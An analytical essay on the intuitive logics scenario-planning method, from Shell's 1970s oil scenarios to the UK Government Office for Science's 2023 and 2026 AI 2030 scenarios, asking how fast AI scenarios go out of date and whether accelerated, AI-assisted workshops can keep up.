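# Whether intuitive logics scenario workshops suit fast-moving AI development

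## What is an intuitive logics workshop, and what was it designed to do?

Intuitive logics is a method of scenario planning. A group of people, usually managers from one organisation working with an outside facilitator, asks what could change the world around that organisation and develops a few contrasting stories about the future, most often four. The group doesn't assign probabilities to the stories, which only have to be plausible. According to Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, a story is plausible if the group agrees that it is broadly reasonable. Two rival schools look for the most probable futures and rely on consultants who can run quantitative models. Intuitive logics is the most used approach, as Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire note in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*.

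The intuitive logics method comes from the oil industry, where companies make commitments that last for decades. Planners have since used scenarios for artificial intelligence (AI), where the best systems of one year can look weak the next. The British government built a set of AI scenarios for 2030 in 2023 and rebuilt it in 2026. Whether a workshop can handle a subject that changes this fast depends on what the participants do and what they assume.

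### Shell and the oil shock

The method grew out of the work of Herman Kahn, a former nuclear scientist who wrote scenarios at two American research institutes, the RAND Corporation and the Hudson Institute, in the 1950s and 1960s. According to McKiernan (2016) in *Prospective thinking scenario planning meets neuroscience*, Shell adopted the approach in the late 1960s as a challenge to heavily quantitative forecasting.

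Shell had good reason to distrust forecasts. In 1965 it had introduced a planning system that covered its oil business from the well to the petrol station, with a six-year horizon. Pierre Wack, an economist who ran Shell's study of its business environment from 1971 to 1981, wrote in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) that managers had unconsciously built the system for a world of "more of the same". Six years was also too short for a company whose projects took so long to finish. So Shell asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to look fifteen years ahead. Their studies suggested that the market was about to swing from oversupply to scarcity, which a system that extended past trends could not plan for.

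Wack's early attempt at an alternative, at Shell's French subsidiary, was an instructive failure. He and his colleagues combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, to produce four scenarios. These gave managers only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting" strategies.

Separating uncertain developments from settled ones did help. A predetermined element is a development that planners can treat as settled in every scenario, because its causes have already happened or almost certainly will. Wack's example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain also knows that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares some days later.

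Wack and his colleagues looked for the same thing in oil. They reviewed the exporting countries one by one and found none with both ample reserves and ample ability to spend the proceeds. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but little use for more money, while Indonesia needed the money but didn't have enough oil. So no exporter had both the ability and the incentive to pump as much as the rich countries were going to want.

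In September 1972, the team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. In one family, oil supplies were disrupted in 1975. In the other, there was enough oil, and the planners wrote these scenarios partly to embarrass anyone who believed them. One required three miracles at once: rich finds in every oil province, exporters happy to drain their reserves, and no war or accident to strain a system without spare capacity. In the 1973 scenarios, the team treated the disruption as predetermined but left open its date, its size and how people would react. That October, the Yom Kippur War broke out and Arab states imposed an oil embargo.

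In its company history, Shell (2013) says that its decision makers "were mentally prepared for the worst". But by Wack's account, although the audience had seemed to enjoy the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on them afterwards. The 1973 scenarios were better received, and the embargo convinced the remaining doubters. According to Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Shell learned from this, and its later scenarios belonged more to senior leaders and had far deeper impact.

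Outsiders have also found the legend exaggerated. Andersson (2021), who worked through the scenario archive for *Ghost in a Shell*, regards much of the later retelling as myth-making and argues that Shell also used the scenarios to influence what governments and the public expected of oil. Madureira, who examined whether the shock was foreseeable, counts Wack and his colleague Ted Newland among three men who guessed what was coming, and writes that their predictions "almost succeeded". That seems about right, since they got the cause and direction right but were about two years off on the date.

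People often describe the method as designed for multi-year corporate planning. That description broadly fits even its founding success, which concerned a sudden oil embargo, because the pressure behind the embargo had built up over years in reserves and import figures that an oil company had time to study. Shell's decisions were also slow. A new oil facility typically took five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off, so Wack's team worked out how much Shell would regret preparing for a disruption that then came five or fifteen years late.

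So the method was meant for organisations whose commitments extend further into the future than their forecasts. It can also cover a fast event if slow forces produce it. Shell could hardly have considered only gradual change, because a single event can abruptly make a whole investment strategy obsolete, as Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005) observe in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*. Wack ended his article by remarking that the time between decisions had kept shrinking, so his team also had to develop short-term scenarios.

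Peter Schwartz, a disciple of Wack, took the method beyond Shell. By Andersson's account, Schwartz, Wack and a colleague founded the Global Business Network in 1988, a consultancy that used scenarios to train the leaders of very large companies. Its approach included crossing two uncertainties to get four stories, a technique that FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty* describes as one of the simplest and best known. Wack had tried much the same thing in France and found it inadequate, but his complaint was about crossing obvious uncertainties, and much of the modern workshop is spent looking for less obvious ones.

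### The eight stages

Practitioners disagree on how many steps the method has. Rowe and colleagues found versions with six to fourteen steps. The eight-stage version below follows *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*, by Wright, Bradfield and Cairns. The example used to illustrate it is an invented gas supplier that heats a mid-sized city and owns the ageing pipes under its streets.

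In stage 1, the participants set the agenda by agreeing on the issue that worries them, how they will work, and the target year, which is the future year the stories will describe. The gas company's managers want to know how much to spend on new pipes. They choose 2041, fifteen years away, because pipes laid now must still be earning money then.

In stage 2, participants collect driving forces, which are trends or pressures outside the organisation that shape its future. They first write these down alone, one to a sticky note, and then pool them, often with a checklist that runs from politics and economics to technology and law. In one exercise that Wright, Bradfield and Cairns use as an illustration, the notes are numbered up to at least 124. The gas managers write "price of imported gas", "grants for heat pumps", "number of trained installers", "carbon tax" and "more people living alone".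 Somebody also points out a predetermined element. Everyone who will be over 75 in 2041 is already over 60, so the company can count its future elderly customers now.

The group then sorts the notes into clusters of forces that influence one another and names each cluster (stage 3). Grants, boiler regulations and the carbon tax become "how hard the government pushes homes off gas". Pipeline politics and world demand become "the cost of imported gas". Installer numbers and heat pump prices become "how fast households switch to heat pumps". Next, the group describes two extreme but plausible outcomes for each cluster in the target year (stage 4). For example, imported gas might cost a little less than today or three times as much.

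Most of the material drops out at stage 5. The participants chart each cluster by how much it matters to the issue and how hard it is to predict. The group then picks two critical uncertainties, which are driving forces, or clusters of them, that score high on both. Living alone is hard to predict but makes little difference to pipes. Ageing matters but is predictable, so it goes into all the stories as background. The managers pick government pressure and the cost of gas.

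In stage 6 they turn each of the two into an axis, a line between its two extreme outcomes. Crossing the axes produces a two-by-two matrix, with one scenario in each quarter. In stage 7 the group lists the broad features of each scenario, and usually gives it a name that people will remember. The gas company's matrix might look like this:

| | Government leaves heating to households | Government bans new gas boilers |
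|---|---|---|
| **Imported gas stays cheap** | *Pilot Light*: most homes keep their boilers and few people think about heating at all | *Cold Turkey*: homes leave gas because they must, and resent it |
| **Imported gas triples in price** | *Thick Jumpers*: richer homes switch, poorer ones turn the heating down | *The Big Switch*: nearly everybody leaves gas, and quickly |

In Stage 8, small groups each write the storyline for one scenario, with key events in order and a reason for every step. In *Cold Turkey*, a coalition takes office in 2029 and needs a climate promise it can keep. It bans new gas boilers from 2033, because heat pumps have become cheap enough for the ban to survive a vote. Installers cannot meet the demand, waiting lists cause a scandal, the state trains thousands more installers, and by 2041 only one home in four burns gas. The company itself does not appear because, as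 Wright and colleagues (2019) explain, the stories in the basic method cover only the organisation's surroundings, and the managers ask afterwards how they would fare there.

They do this by setting their options against the four scenarios in a grid. Replacing all the pipes earns a tick in *Pilot Light* and a cross almost everywhere else. The exercise tends to favour options like replacing them district by district, with the freedom to stop, which is tolerable in all four scenarios though the best choice in none. The marking is informal, and Wright and colleagues complain that the basic method offers no way to trade one objective against another, such as the gas company's profit against keeping its elderly customers warm.

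### Three aims, of which the workshop directly serves two

Wright, Bradfield and Cairns (2013), in *Does the intuitive logics method*, reviewed the literature and identified three aims for which organisations use scenarios. They use them to understand how one state of the world causes another, to challenge conventional thinking so that managers see their situation differently, and to improve decisions about strategy.

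They conclude that the method's design addresses the first two directly. Of the additions that other researchers have proposed, only one addresses decisions directly: a formal procedure that ranks every option against every objective in every scenario and adds up the ranks. On this ground they call the term "scenario planning" a misnomer, because the basic workshop contains so little planning. (Whether workshops achieve even the first two aims is a separate matter, and published accounts are mostly success stories.)

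Wack would probably not have minded much that a workshop can end without a decision. He wrote that exploratory scenarios were meant to produce understanding rather than action, and after the disappointment of 1972 he decided that his real aim was to change how managers saw the world. But he also had Shell's planning staff to apply this new view to refineries and tankers. An organisation that only holds a workshop has done the part that changes minds, but it still has to decide what to do.

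### What the procedure takes for granted

The eight stages work for the gas company because its business has some convenient properties, which nobody in the workshop needs to mention.

The method assumes that participants know their subject, as a gas company's managers know about gas. Everything in the stories starts as a note written by a participant, and the later stages mostly rearrange and discard these notes. Wack could ask Shell's own exploration staff how likely it was that each oil province held enough oil to meet demand in 1985, and they told him 30%. Facilitators can bring in what the field calls "remarkable people", outsiders with expert or unorthodox views, but a group that knows a subject mainly from the news will write down what the news has reported. Rowe and colleagues warn that recent experience biases the choice of driving forces even among people who know their field. AI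 might violate the assumption because rather few people know what the newest systems can do, and many of them work at the companies that build those systems.

The two axes can also vary separately. A government may push homes off gas whether gas is cheap or expensive, so all four quarters of the matrix hold a believable story. If the managers had instead paired the cost of gas with how fast households switch to heat pumps, the group would in effect have only one uncertainty, and two of the quarters would be hard to fill, because expensive gas is itself a reason to switch. A practitioner's note from Serious Insights calls such pairs proxies, because choosing either one tends to produce the same story. With AI, the capability of the systems might drive employment, regulation and most other candidates for the second axis, leaving the workshop with a single scale from "less AI" to "more AI".

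Stage 8 also requires participants to get from today to the target year by a chain of steps they understand. Derbyshire and Wright (2017), in *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis*, argue that the method in practice focuses too much on earlier events that cause later ones, and too little on laws that permit or block an action and on the motives of powerful people. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns add that reasoning forward from the present is "downhill thinking", which comes easily but produces plausible, unsurprising stories, because people build them from familiar patterns and whatever is in the media. The Shell case shows that such reasoning can anticipate a shock if its causes are already visible to someone who looks. It might fail for AI if systems that speed up AI research lead to changes whose causes nobody in the workshop could have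 described beforehand.

Finally, the method assumes that the driving forces will stay important until the organisation has acted on the scenarios. A conventional exercise can take six months or more, and the organisation then needs time to act on the result. Ramírez, Lang and colleagues (2026) set out to shorten the exercise in *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios*. The delay hardly matters for the gas company, because its pipes and customers will be much the same next spring, and a driving force that was important at the first session will still be important when the managers vote on the budget. AI might violate this assumption more simply than the others, if what the systems can do changes materially before the scenarios are finished.

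## Do AI scenarios go out of date before they are used?

The gas company can wait for a budget meeting to use its scenarios without much harm. Comparing the British government's 2023 AI scenarios with their 2026 replacements helps show whether a government can do the same with AI. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and officials on science and long-term issues, made both sets in much the same way.

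### How GO-Science built the first set

The Government Office for Science built its scenarios quickly to inform the AI safety summit that the British government hosted in November 2023. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government departments contributed through workshops and rounds of review. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how the team grouped 27 uncertainties into five critical ones: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how much people and businesses use it, and how well countries cooperate. The team then turned each of these into an axis, with 2030 as the target year.

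Up to this point, the process resembled Shell's method. But a two-by-two matrix has room for only two axes, and GO-Science wanted to keep all five. Five axes with two possible outcomes each give 32 combinations, far too many to write up as stories. To reduce the number, the team used morphological analysis, which means listing the possible values of many uncertainties and discarding combinations that do not fit together. The team compared each outcome with every outcome on the other axes, which took only 40 judgements. Each incompatible pair ruled out the eight combinations that contained it. Thirteen combinations remained. The experts voted on these, and the team wrote up the five that seemed most diverse and interesting.

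The result is a hybrid, so if these scenarios failed, that would not necessarily count against intuitive logics. But the difference matters little to how quickly the scenarios go out of date. Experts in workshops still supplied much of the material, and the stories came without probabilities. Comparing pairs affects which stories get written but has no obvious effect on how long they stay current.

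GO-Science worked fast but did not publish its report, dated January 2024, until April 2025. By then readers could already check parts of it, because each scenario listed turning points in 2025 and a third of that year had passed. In the scenario called AI Disappoints, investors flee and many start-ups collapse in a 2025 "AI bust". Outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% that year, according to figures that GO-Science itself later cited. AI "Wild West", in which cheap and capable AI services from authoritarian states go on sale around the world in 2025, was a better guess. But in January 2025, three months before GO-Science published the report, the Chinese company DeepSeek had already released a system that it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs.

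The team had warned in the first set that some aspects of the scenarios might "soon become dated", given the pace of AI development.

### What changed in the second set

GO-Science released the second set of scenarios on 15 June 2026, after working with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) says that the team reviewed the five critical uncertainties and broadly kept them. The team separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI and what that does to jobs are separate matters, and moved constraints such as computing power and data into capability, leaving six uncertainties. It rewrote all the evidence and stories. It also dropped one scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, merged its themes into another, and added a more hopeful one called Augmented Growth.

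GO-Science scores every scenario from 1 to 5 on each axis. The table gives the 2023 score, then the 2026 score, under the 2026 axis names. Labour displacement has no 2023 score.

| 2026 scenario (nearest 2023 scenario) | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (AI Disappoints) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| Open Frontier (AI "Wild West") | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
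| Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy (AI Disrupts the Workforce) | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Take-Off (Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge) | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |

These scores come from the scenarios themselves, not from Annex C of the 2026 report, which lists the changes since the first set but is not reliable. Annex C gives access in Slow Burn as 2, but it is 3 in both the online scenario and GO-Science's PDF edition. It also omits four changes: lower capability and lower security in Transformation Economy, and higher access and lower adoption in Take-Off.

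Half of the twenty comparable scores changed, and the reasons GO-Science gives are mostly about scenario design rather than ageing. Security in Take-Off fell from 4 to 1 because the team had added the themes of the scenario it dropped, which had scored 1. Capability in Open Frontier fell from 3 to 1 because the team wanted a second story about slow progress.

The most important change is in the meaning of a capability score of 1, which both AI Disappoints and its successor, Slow Burn, have. In 2023, the low end of the capability axis was a world of gradual improvement, in which AI systems in 2030 could manage only "call and response" under human oversight. In AI Disappoints, AI systems still struggle with multi-step tasks and with making good video, and only a few organisations have got semi-autonomous agents to work.

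By 2026, GO-Science wrote that AI systems "already operate with high autonomy". It now defines a score of 1 as a world whose systems are substantially more capable than those of 2026. In Slow Burn, the scenario in which AI is meant to disappoint people, AI writes nearly all code, and systems of agents plan, delegate and check one another's work.

In about two and a half years, AI passed a lower bound that was meant to hold for seven. This is partly because the target year is fixed. The range of plausible outcomes has to narrow as that year gets closer, and it narrows mainly from below because AI systems seldom get worse. But a technology advancing at an even pace would not have passed the bottom of the range with more than half of the time left.

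### The new lower bound, four months on

At the new low end of the capability axis, AI systems in 2030 automate many digital tasks but struggle with longer, open-ended ones and are not fully reliable. They cannot learn continuously after release. They support scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs".

The part about breakthroughs was in doubt within four months. In October 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long a computer needs to solve a certain kind of logic problem. Many other results in computer science relied on it. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Two days later, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can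 focus. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). But a mathematician, Carlo Pagano, guided Google DeepMind's agents when they proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory that autumn, as Radar Digital reported in December.

GO-Science has a defence. Even where progress is slow, it allows AI to outperform experts in "verifiable domains", which its glossary defines as those where a computer can automatically check whether an answer is correct. The examples are coding, certain parts of mathematics, and games like chess. Proofs fit this definition very well, because a program can check every step. Developers can therefore let a model try a problem again and again and reward it when it succeeds, which they can't do with a housing policy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent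 acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks with answers that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. On this view the "breakthroughs" of the lower bound are the kind that need a laboratory, and it still stands. (The examples of scientific progress in Slow Burn are new drugs and new materials.)

This defence is only partly convincing. In the slow scenarios, GO-Science lists software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as fields where AI outperforms experts. It adds mathematics only in the next group of scenarios, where progress has continued at its current rate until 2030. It is also hard to see how a system could outperform mathematicians without producing breakthroughs, since breakthroughs are a large part of the best mathematicians' work. The lower bound needs a qualification such as "except where a computer can check the answer".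 With that qualification, it describes a 2030 that is still possible.

The claim about open-ended tasks has held up better. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, included some tasks that call for judgement in its November 2026 tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

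In the slow scenarios, AI systems in 2030 also "accelerate but do not fully automate" AI research. This was already roughly true in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment in which METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, but METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. This does not contradict GO-Science's description, but GO-Science meant it for the slowest plausible 2030.

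### What a delay costs

METR's best-known measure, the task time horizon, can be used to quantify delay. METR times skilled people on a large collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours or that it can replace somebody for a day and a half. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

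If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *m*/*d* during a delay of *m* months. The table shows this factor for METR's recent rate and for an older doubling-time estimate of seven months.

| Delay | What might take this long | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | A hurried exercise | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
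| 6 months | A conventional exercise | 3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 18 months | The 2023 summit to the publication of the first set | 32-fold | 6-fold |
| 30 months | The first GO-Science set to the second | 320-fold | 20-fold |

The choice of growth rate hardly matters for an exercise that takes two months, but over thirty months it changes the answer sixteen-fold. GO-Science's 2026 report contains evidence for both rates. Its evidence chapter, which cites publications from 2025, gives a doubling time of about seven months for the length of task AI can complete. According to its introduction, that length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. At the seven-month rate the increase would have been about tenfold, so an official who relied on the evidence chapter would have badly underestimated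 the growth.

The 3.6-month doubling time depends on estimates of how long people need for each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The delay table depends only on the doubling time, though small errors in it compound over long delays. If the doubling time were 10% longer, growth over 18 months would be 23-fold instead of 32-fold, and if it were 10% shorter, growth would be 47-fold. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which METR's published data cannot rule out.

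METR has also had to keep changing its test tasks. METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and the November update added much longer ones. Comparing February's 12 hours with November's 27 hours gives a doubling time of nearly eight months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that progress has slowed.

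In GO-Science's annex on its slow scenarios for 2030, AI completes tasks in software and similar fields that would take an experienced person days. The new horizon of 27 hours is already more than three working days. In the scenarios where progress continues, AI completes tasks that could take a month or longer. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At METR's recent rate, models would reach that around September 2027, and at the seven-month rate around mid-2028. Both dates are well before 2030, but they assume that the trend continues, and the horizons are for tasks with checkable answers that the model still fails half the time.

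That last qualification matters because most government departments do not plan for checkable tasks. GO-Science cautions that METR's data does not directly measure messier kinds of mental work, or how fast people adopt AI. In Britain, adoption has grown far more slowly than the horizon. The share of businesses using AI has more than doubled since late 2023, while the horizon grew 180-fold over much of the same period. Only about one in four businesses now use AI, and fewer than a third of employees in those businesses use it.

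The gap may be wide even inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than had been extrapolated. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because Naam inferred the METR horizons from a different index of capability, but the direction of the gap fits the poor results on METR's own judgement tasks.

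The 32-fold growth is best read as an upper estimate of how far a scenario set falls behind in 18 months, mainly on the capability axis. A department can discount it heavily when planning for schools or pensions, because those plans depend on how fast institutions change, but not when planning for cyberattacks, because attackers can use a new model without waiting for institutions to adapt.

### Which kinds of ageing does GO-Science's reply cover?

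GO-Science anticipated the complaint that its scenarios would go out of date. One of the principles behind its 2026 set, called "2030 trajectory", is to avoid tracking "model-level advances that could soon be outdated" and to describe outcomes in 2030 instead, such as the kinds of mental work at which people still have an advantage over AI. This helps, because the release of a new model next month does not by itself make a claim about 2030 wrong. But a scenario set can age in at least four ways, and the principle does not protect equally well against all of them.

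Facts go out of date fastest. In its 2023 evidence, GO-Science listed Google's Bard among the leading chatbots, noted that visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen for three months in a row, and described an early AI agent, Auto-GPT, that often got stuck in a loop of its own questions and answers. By late 2025 ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users. Outdated facts are embarrassing but easy to correct. The reply also applies well here, because a story about 2030 does not depend on which chatbot was popular in 2023.

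The exception is the near future, where the first set's turning points for 2025 started to go out of date before anybody outside government could read them. The second set has no lists of turning points, and the dated events in its stories fall in 2028 or later, so they will take longer to go out of date. But dropping the lists also removed the part of the stories that an official could have used early on to tell which scenario was unfolding.

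The reply fails for the ends of the axes. These are already statements about outcomes in 2030, which GO-Science expects to last, yet the low end of the capability axis lasted less than three years. Nobody can show before 2030 that an upper bound was too high, but a lower bound is shown to be too low as soon as a system exceeds it. In a field that moves this fast, the low end will therefore usually go out of date first. Before using an old scenario set, a team can easily check whether any existing system already exceeds the lowest capability it describes.

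The choice of axes has aged least. After two and a half years of very fast progress, GO-Science reviewed its five critical uncertainties and changed little except to make labour displacement a separate one. This is evidence for the method, though GO-Science was assessing its own work, and the axes are so broad that they could hardly go out of date. An axis such as "How much will people use it?" would have suited the railways too. The details under the headings have changed more. Continual learning and the efficiency of algorithms are now separate items under capability, and cooperation on climate change is no longer listed under geopolitics.

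Narrower uncertainties can be resolved before the scenarios are finished. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, worked on its AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and revised them along the way. One of its parameters was the 2024 US election, which was decided in November, about five months before the project ended. Broad axes avoid this problem but give planners less information. GO-Science's reply has little bearing on either kind of axis, because an axis lasts if the question behind it stays open, whatever the target year.

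The most important test is whether the scenarios still help somebody make a decision, which depends on the decision as much as on the scenarios. Suppose that in the spring of 2025 an official has to choose between a cheap ten-year contract for a call centre and a more expensive one that the department can leave after two years. She marks both options against the five scenarios of the first set, as the gas company's managers did with their pipes. In AI Disappoints most jobs carry on as before, so the ten-year contract gets a clear tick. A year later, that scenario is barely possible. In its replacement, Slow Burn, customer service is among the areas where AI displaces the most work, so the contract may no longer deserve its tick. The axes and stories were sound, but one out-of-date lower bound made the riskier contract look safer than it was.

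Other decisions would not have suffered. The first set included the recommendation that, whatever happened, the government should improve people's AI skills and work more closely with other countries. That advice is as good in 2026 as it was in 2023, partly because it is so general.

GO-Science reports that departments across government have used the first set and that it is in "regular demand". GO-Science produced the scenarios itself, and demand doesn't show that they improved any decision. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability when it adapted the 2026 set, which suggests that users have begun to correct for ageing scenarios on their own.

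A fixed target year also makes the scenarios less useful, and the reply, if anything, makes this problem worse. GO-Science built the first set about seven years before the target year and the second about four years before it. Many government decisions, such as how many doctors to train, take longer than that to have an effect. GO-Science has added a short outlook to 2040 to each scenario, but warns that outcomes become much more uncertain over that period.

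Most of the delay in this case had little to do with workshops. GO-Science consulted its experts and finished the first set of scenarios by January 2024. The report was published fifteen months later, and readers had no replacement for almost fourteen months after that. Even if the experts had finished in an afternoon, an official who opened the report in April 2025 would have read an account of 2025 that already differed from events.

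## Can the workshop be made fast enough, and what does speed cost?

Prompt publication would have removed most of GO-Science's delay, but the exercise itself also takes time, and its results start to go out of date as soon as the team stops gathering evidence. Practitioners have tried to shorten the workshop, to keep old scenarios useful by watching for signs of change, and, most recently, to automate the work.

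### Starting from the ghost scenario

In *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Ramírez and three colleagues describe an accelerated process that two companies used. Two of the four run scenario programmes at Oxford, and the other two work at the companies. Their method is related to intuitive logics, since they explain that it is one of several approaches that emerged after Shell's and that it is used to explore plausible rather than probable futures.

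The process begins with the "ghost scenario", the unstated future on which an organisation's current strategy is based. *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution* (Lang and Ramírez, 2024) uses the British railways as an example. In July 2022 the air temperature in Britain passed 40°C for the first time, the rails heated to more than 62°C and bent, and operators cancelled many trains. Engineers had built the track as if the climate would stay the same. Similarly, a department that signs a ten-year call-centre contract assumes it will still need people to answer the phones in ten years, even if nobody wrote that down.

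Starting from the ghost scenario saves time because the organisation already has one and only needs to notice it. Participants in a conventional workshop collect everything that could change and then discard most of it. In the accelerated process, the team lists the assumptions behind the strategy, agrees with senior managers on three to five to challenge, and researches only how those could prove wrong. Language models help with the research and writing. Every story contradicts an assumption the managers rely on, so they have an obvious reason to read it.

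Fazer, a Finnish maker of confectionery and bread, tried this in 2024. Its managers had begun with questions such as what would happen if sales volumes fell by a tenth or more, which were about Fazer rather than the outside events that might cause the fall. The strategy team then interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions they agreed the business was making, many of them about raw materials. Management narrowed these to three or four, but when 20 senior people from procurement, research, finance and other departments met for two days at the end of March, they worked on eight. The team explored the results further with language models and asked outside experts to check the drafts.

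A month after the workshop, and within two months of starting, the team had about half a dozen scenarios. It dropped a few that were too similar or were not relevant to the core assumptions. In one scenario, climate change badly damaged the crops that Fazer depends on, and the countermeasures failed. Until then, the team had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions.

Unum Limited, a British insurer that sells employee benefits such as income protection, had more reason to think about AI, because its sales depend on how many people have jobs. It started in January 2025 and had to give its board a draft 2030 strategy that May. The strategy team found from a recent survey and interviews that executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with AI moderately disrupting employment. The team sorted these assumptions into 15 topics, used language models to find sources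 on each, and read the sources itself.

In February, Unum's specialists spent a day with public affairs consultants and an executive who had recently helped to lead a competitor. Groups received cards with opposing claims, for example that AI creates highly skilled jobs or that it displaces workers widely. They worked out chains of events that led to a set of such outcomes by 2040, ten years beyond the strategy, and the participants then merged chains that overlapped. The resulting scenarios tested assumptions about whether AI would mainly displace jobs or create better ones, and how far the government would intervene in the labour market. The ghost scenario and three alternatives gave Unum four stories, the same number as a two-by-two matrix would have produced. A language model wrote them up, the team used AI to make a three-minute video of each, and the executives discussed them in March.

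### How much time does this save?

Both companies finished in under three months, whereas a conventional exercise can take six months or more. This is encouraging, but Ramírez and colleagues are reporting on their own method, and neither company ran a conventional exercise alongside it. Unum might have finished by mid-March with any method, since its board was waiting.

Ramírez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce the stories and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. The language models sped up the workshop as a whole less than these figures suggest, because the estimates cover only that step. They also include time saved on videos, which Ramírez and colleagues say the companies would not have made without AI.

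A rule of thumb from an earlier MIT Sloan Management Review article, which Ramírez co-wrote in 2017, limits how much time faster production can save. Organisations should expect to spend twice as long setting expectations and deciding what the scenarios are for as producing them. Production is then at most a third of the work, so halving the time it takes would save at most a sixth of the total, or one month of a six-month exercise. Most of the gain at Fazer and Unum therefore probably came from narrowing the subject and having a deadline, which a department could do without AI.

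For AI scenarios, the length of the exercise matters less than how often it is repeated. The evidence behind a scenario set is oldest just before a new set replaces it. Its age is then the time between the starts of the two exercises plus the length of the new one. Suppose a department starts a six-month exercise every January. When each new set arrives, the old one rests on evidence from 18 months earlier. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the task time horizon would have grown 32-fold since then. Cutting the exercise to two months reduces this to 15-fold, and running that shorter exercise every six months reduces it to about fivefold, which is tolerable for many decisions. But Fazer's workshop alone took 40 working days of senior people's time, and few organisations would commit that much to one subject twice a year.

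### What the slow parts were for

Wack wanted to change how managers saw the world, and such changes seldom happen on a schedule. At Rolls-Royce, one of the cases in the 2017 article, about 25 managers studied topics from counterfeit parts to migration before they met. They then spent three days presenting and arguing, and needed several rounds to reduce 12 scenarios to three. Afterwards, management rejected any investment proposal that did not take all three into account.

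At Unum, the executives who would decide on the strategy mainly met the scenarios as finished videos. Ramírez and colleagues report that the videos quickly gave the executives a shared understanding. That is useful in a meeting, but an executive who has watched a future for three minutes has not had to defend it against a colleague. (How far any workshop changes its participants' judgement is a separate question.)

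The loss depends on which part of the work the language model takes over. At Unum, people worked out the chains of events and the model only wrote them up. Persson, Amann and colleagues handed over more in *Co-Creating the Future with AI*. They ran a one-day workshop for ten managers of a Swedish municipal company that was planning its recycling systems. Two groups each chose one direction for each of seven themes, such as abundant or scarce energy. A facilitator typed the choices into ChatGPT 3.5, and the managers listened to a presentation while it produced the scenarios.

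The ten managers had two new scenarios to discuss the same day, which is about as fast as a workshop can be. Six of them answered a survey afterwards and tended to agree that creating the scenarios gave them a sense of ownership and that ChatGPT had added value, although there was no comparison group. But the two scenarios were similar in style, and much of the text only restates the chosen trends in full sentences. The scenarios mostly leave out why one event leads to another, which participants in an ordinary workshop have to work out in stage 8. The best moment may have been accidental, when ChatGPT treated as good news something that some managers thought was bad, and they started to argue about it.

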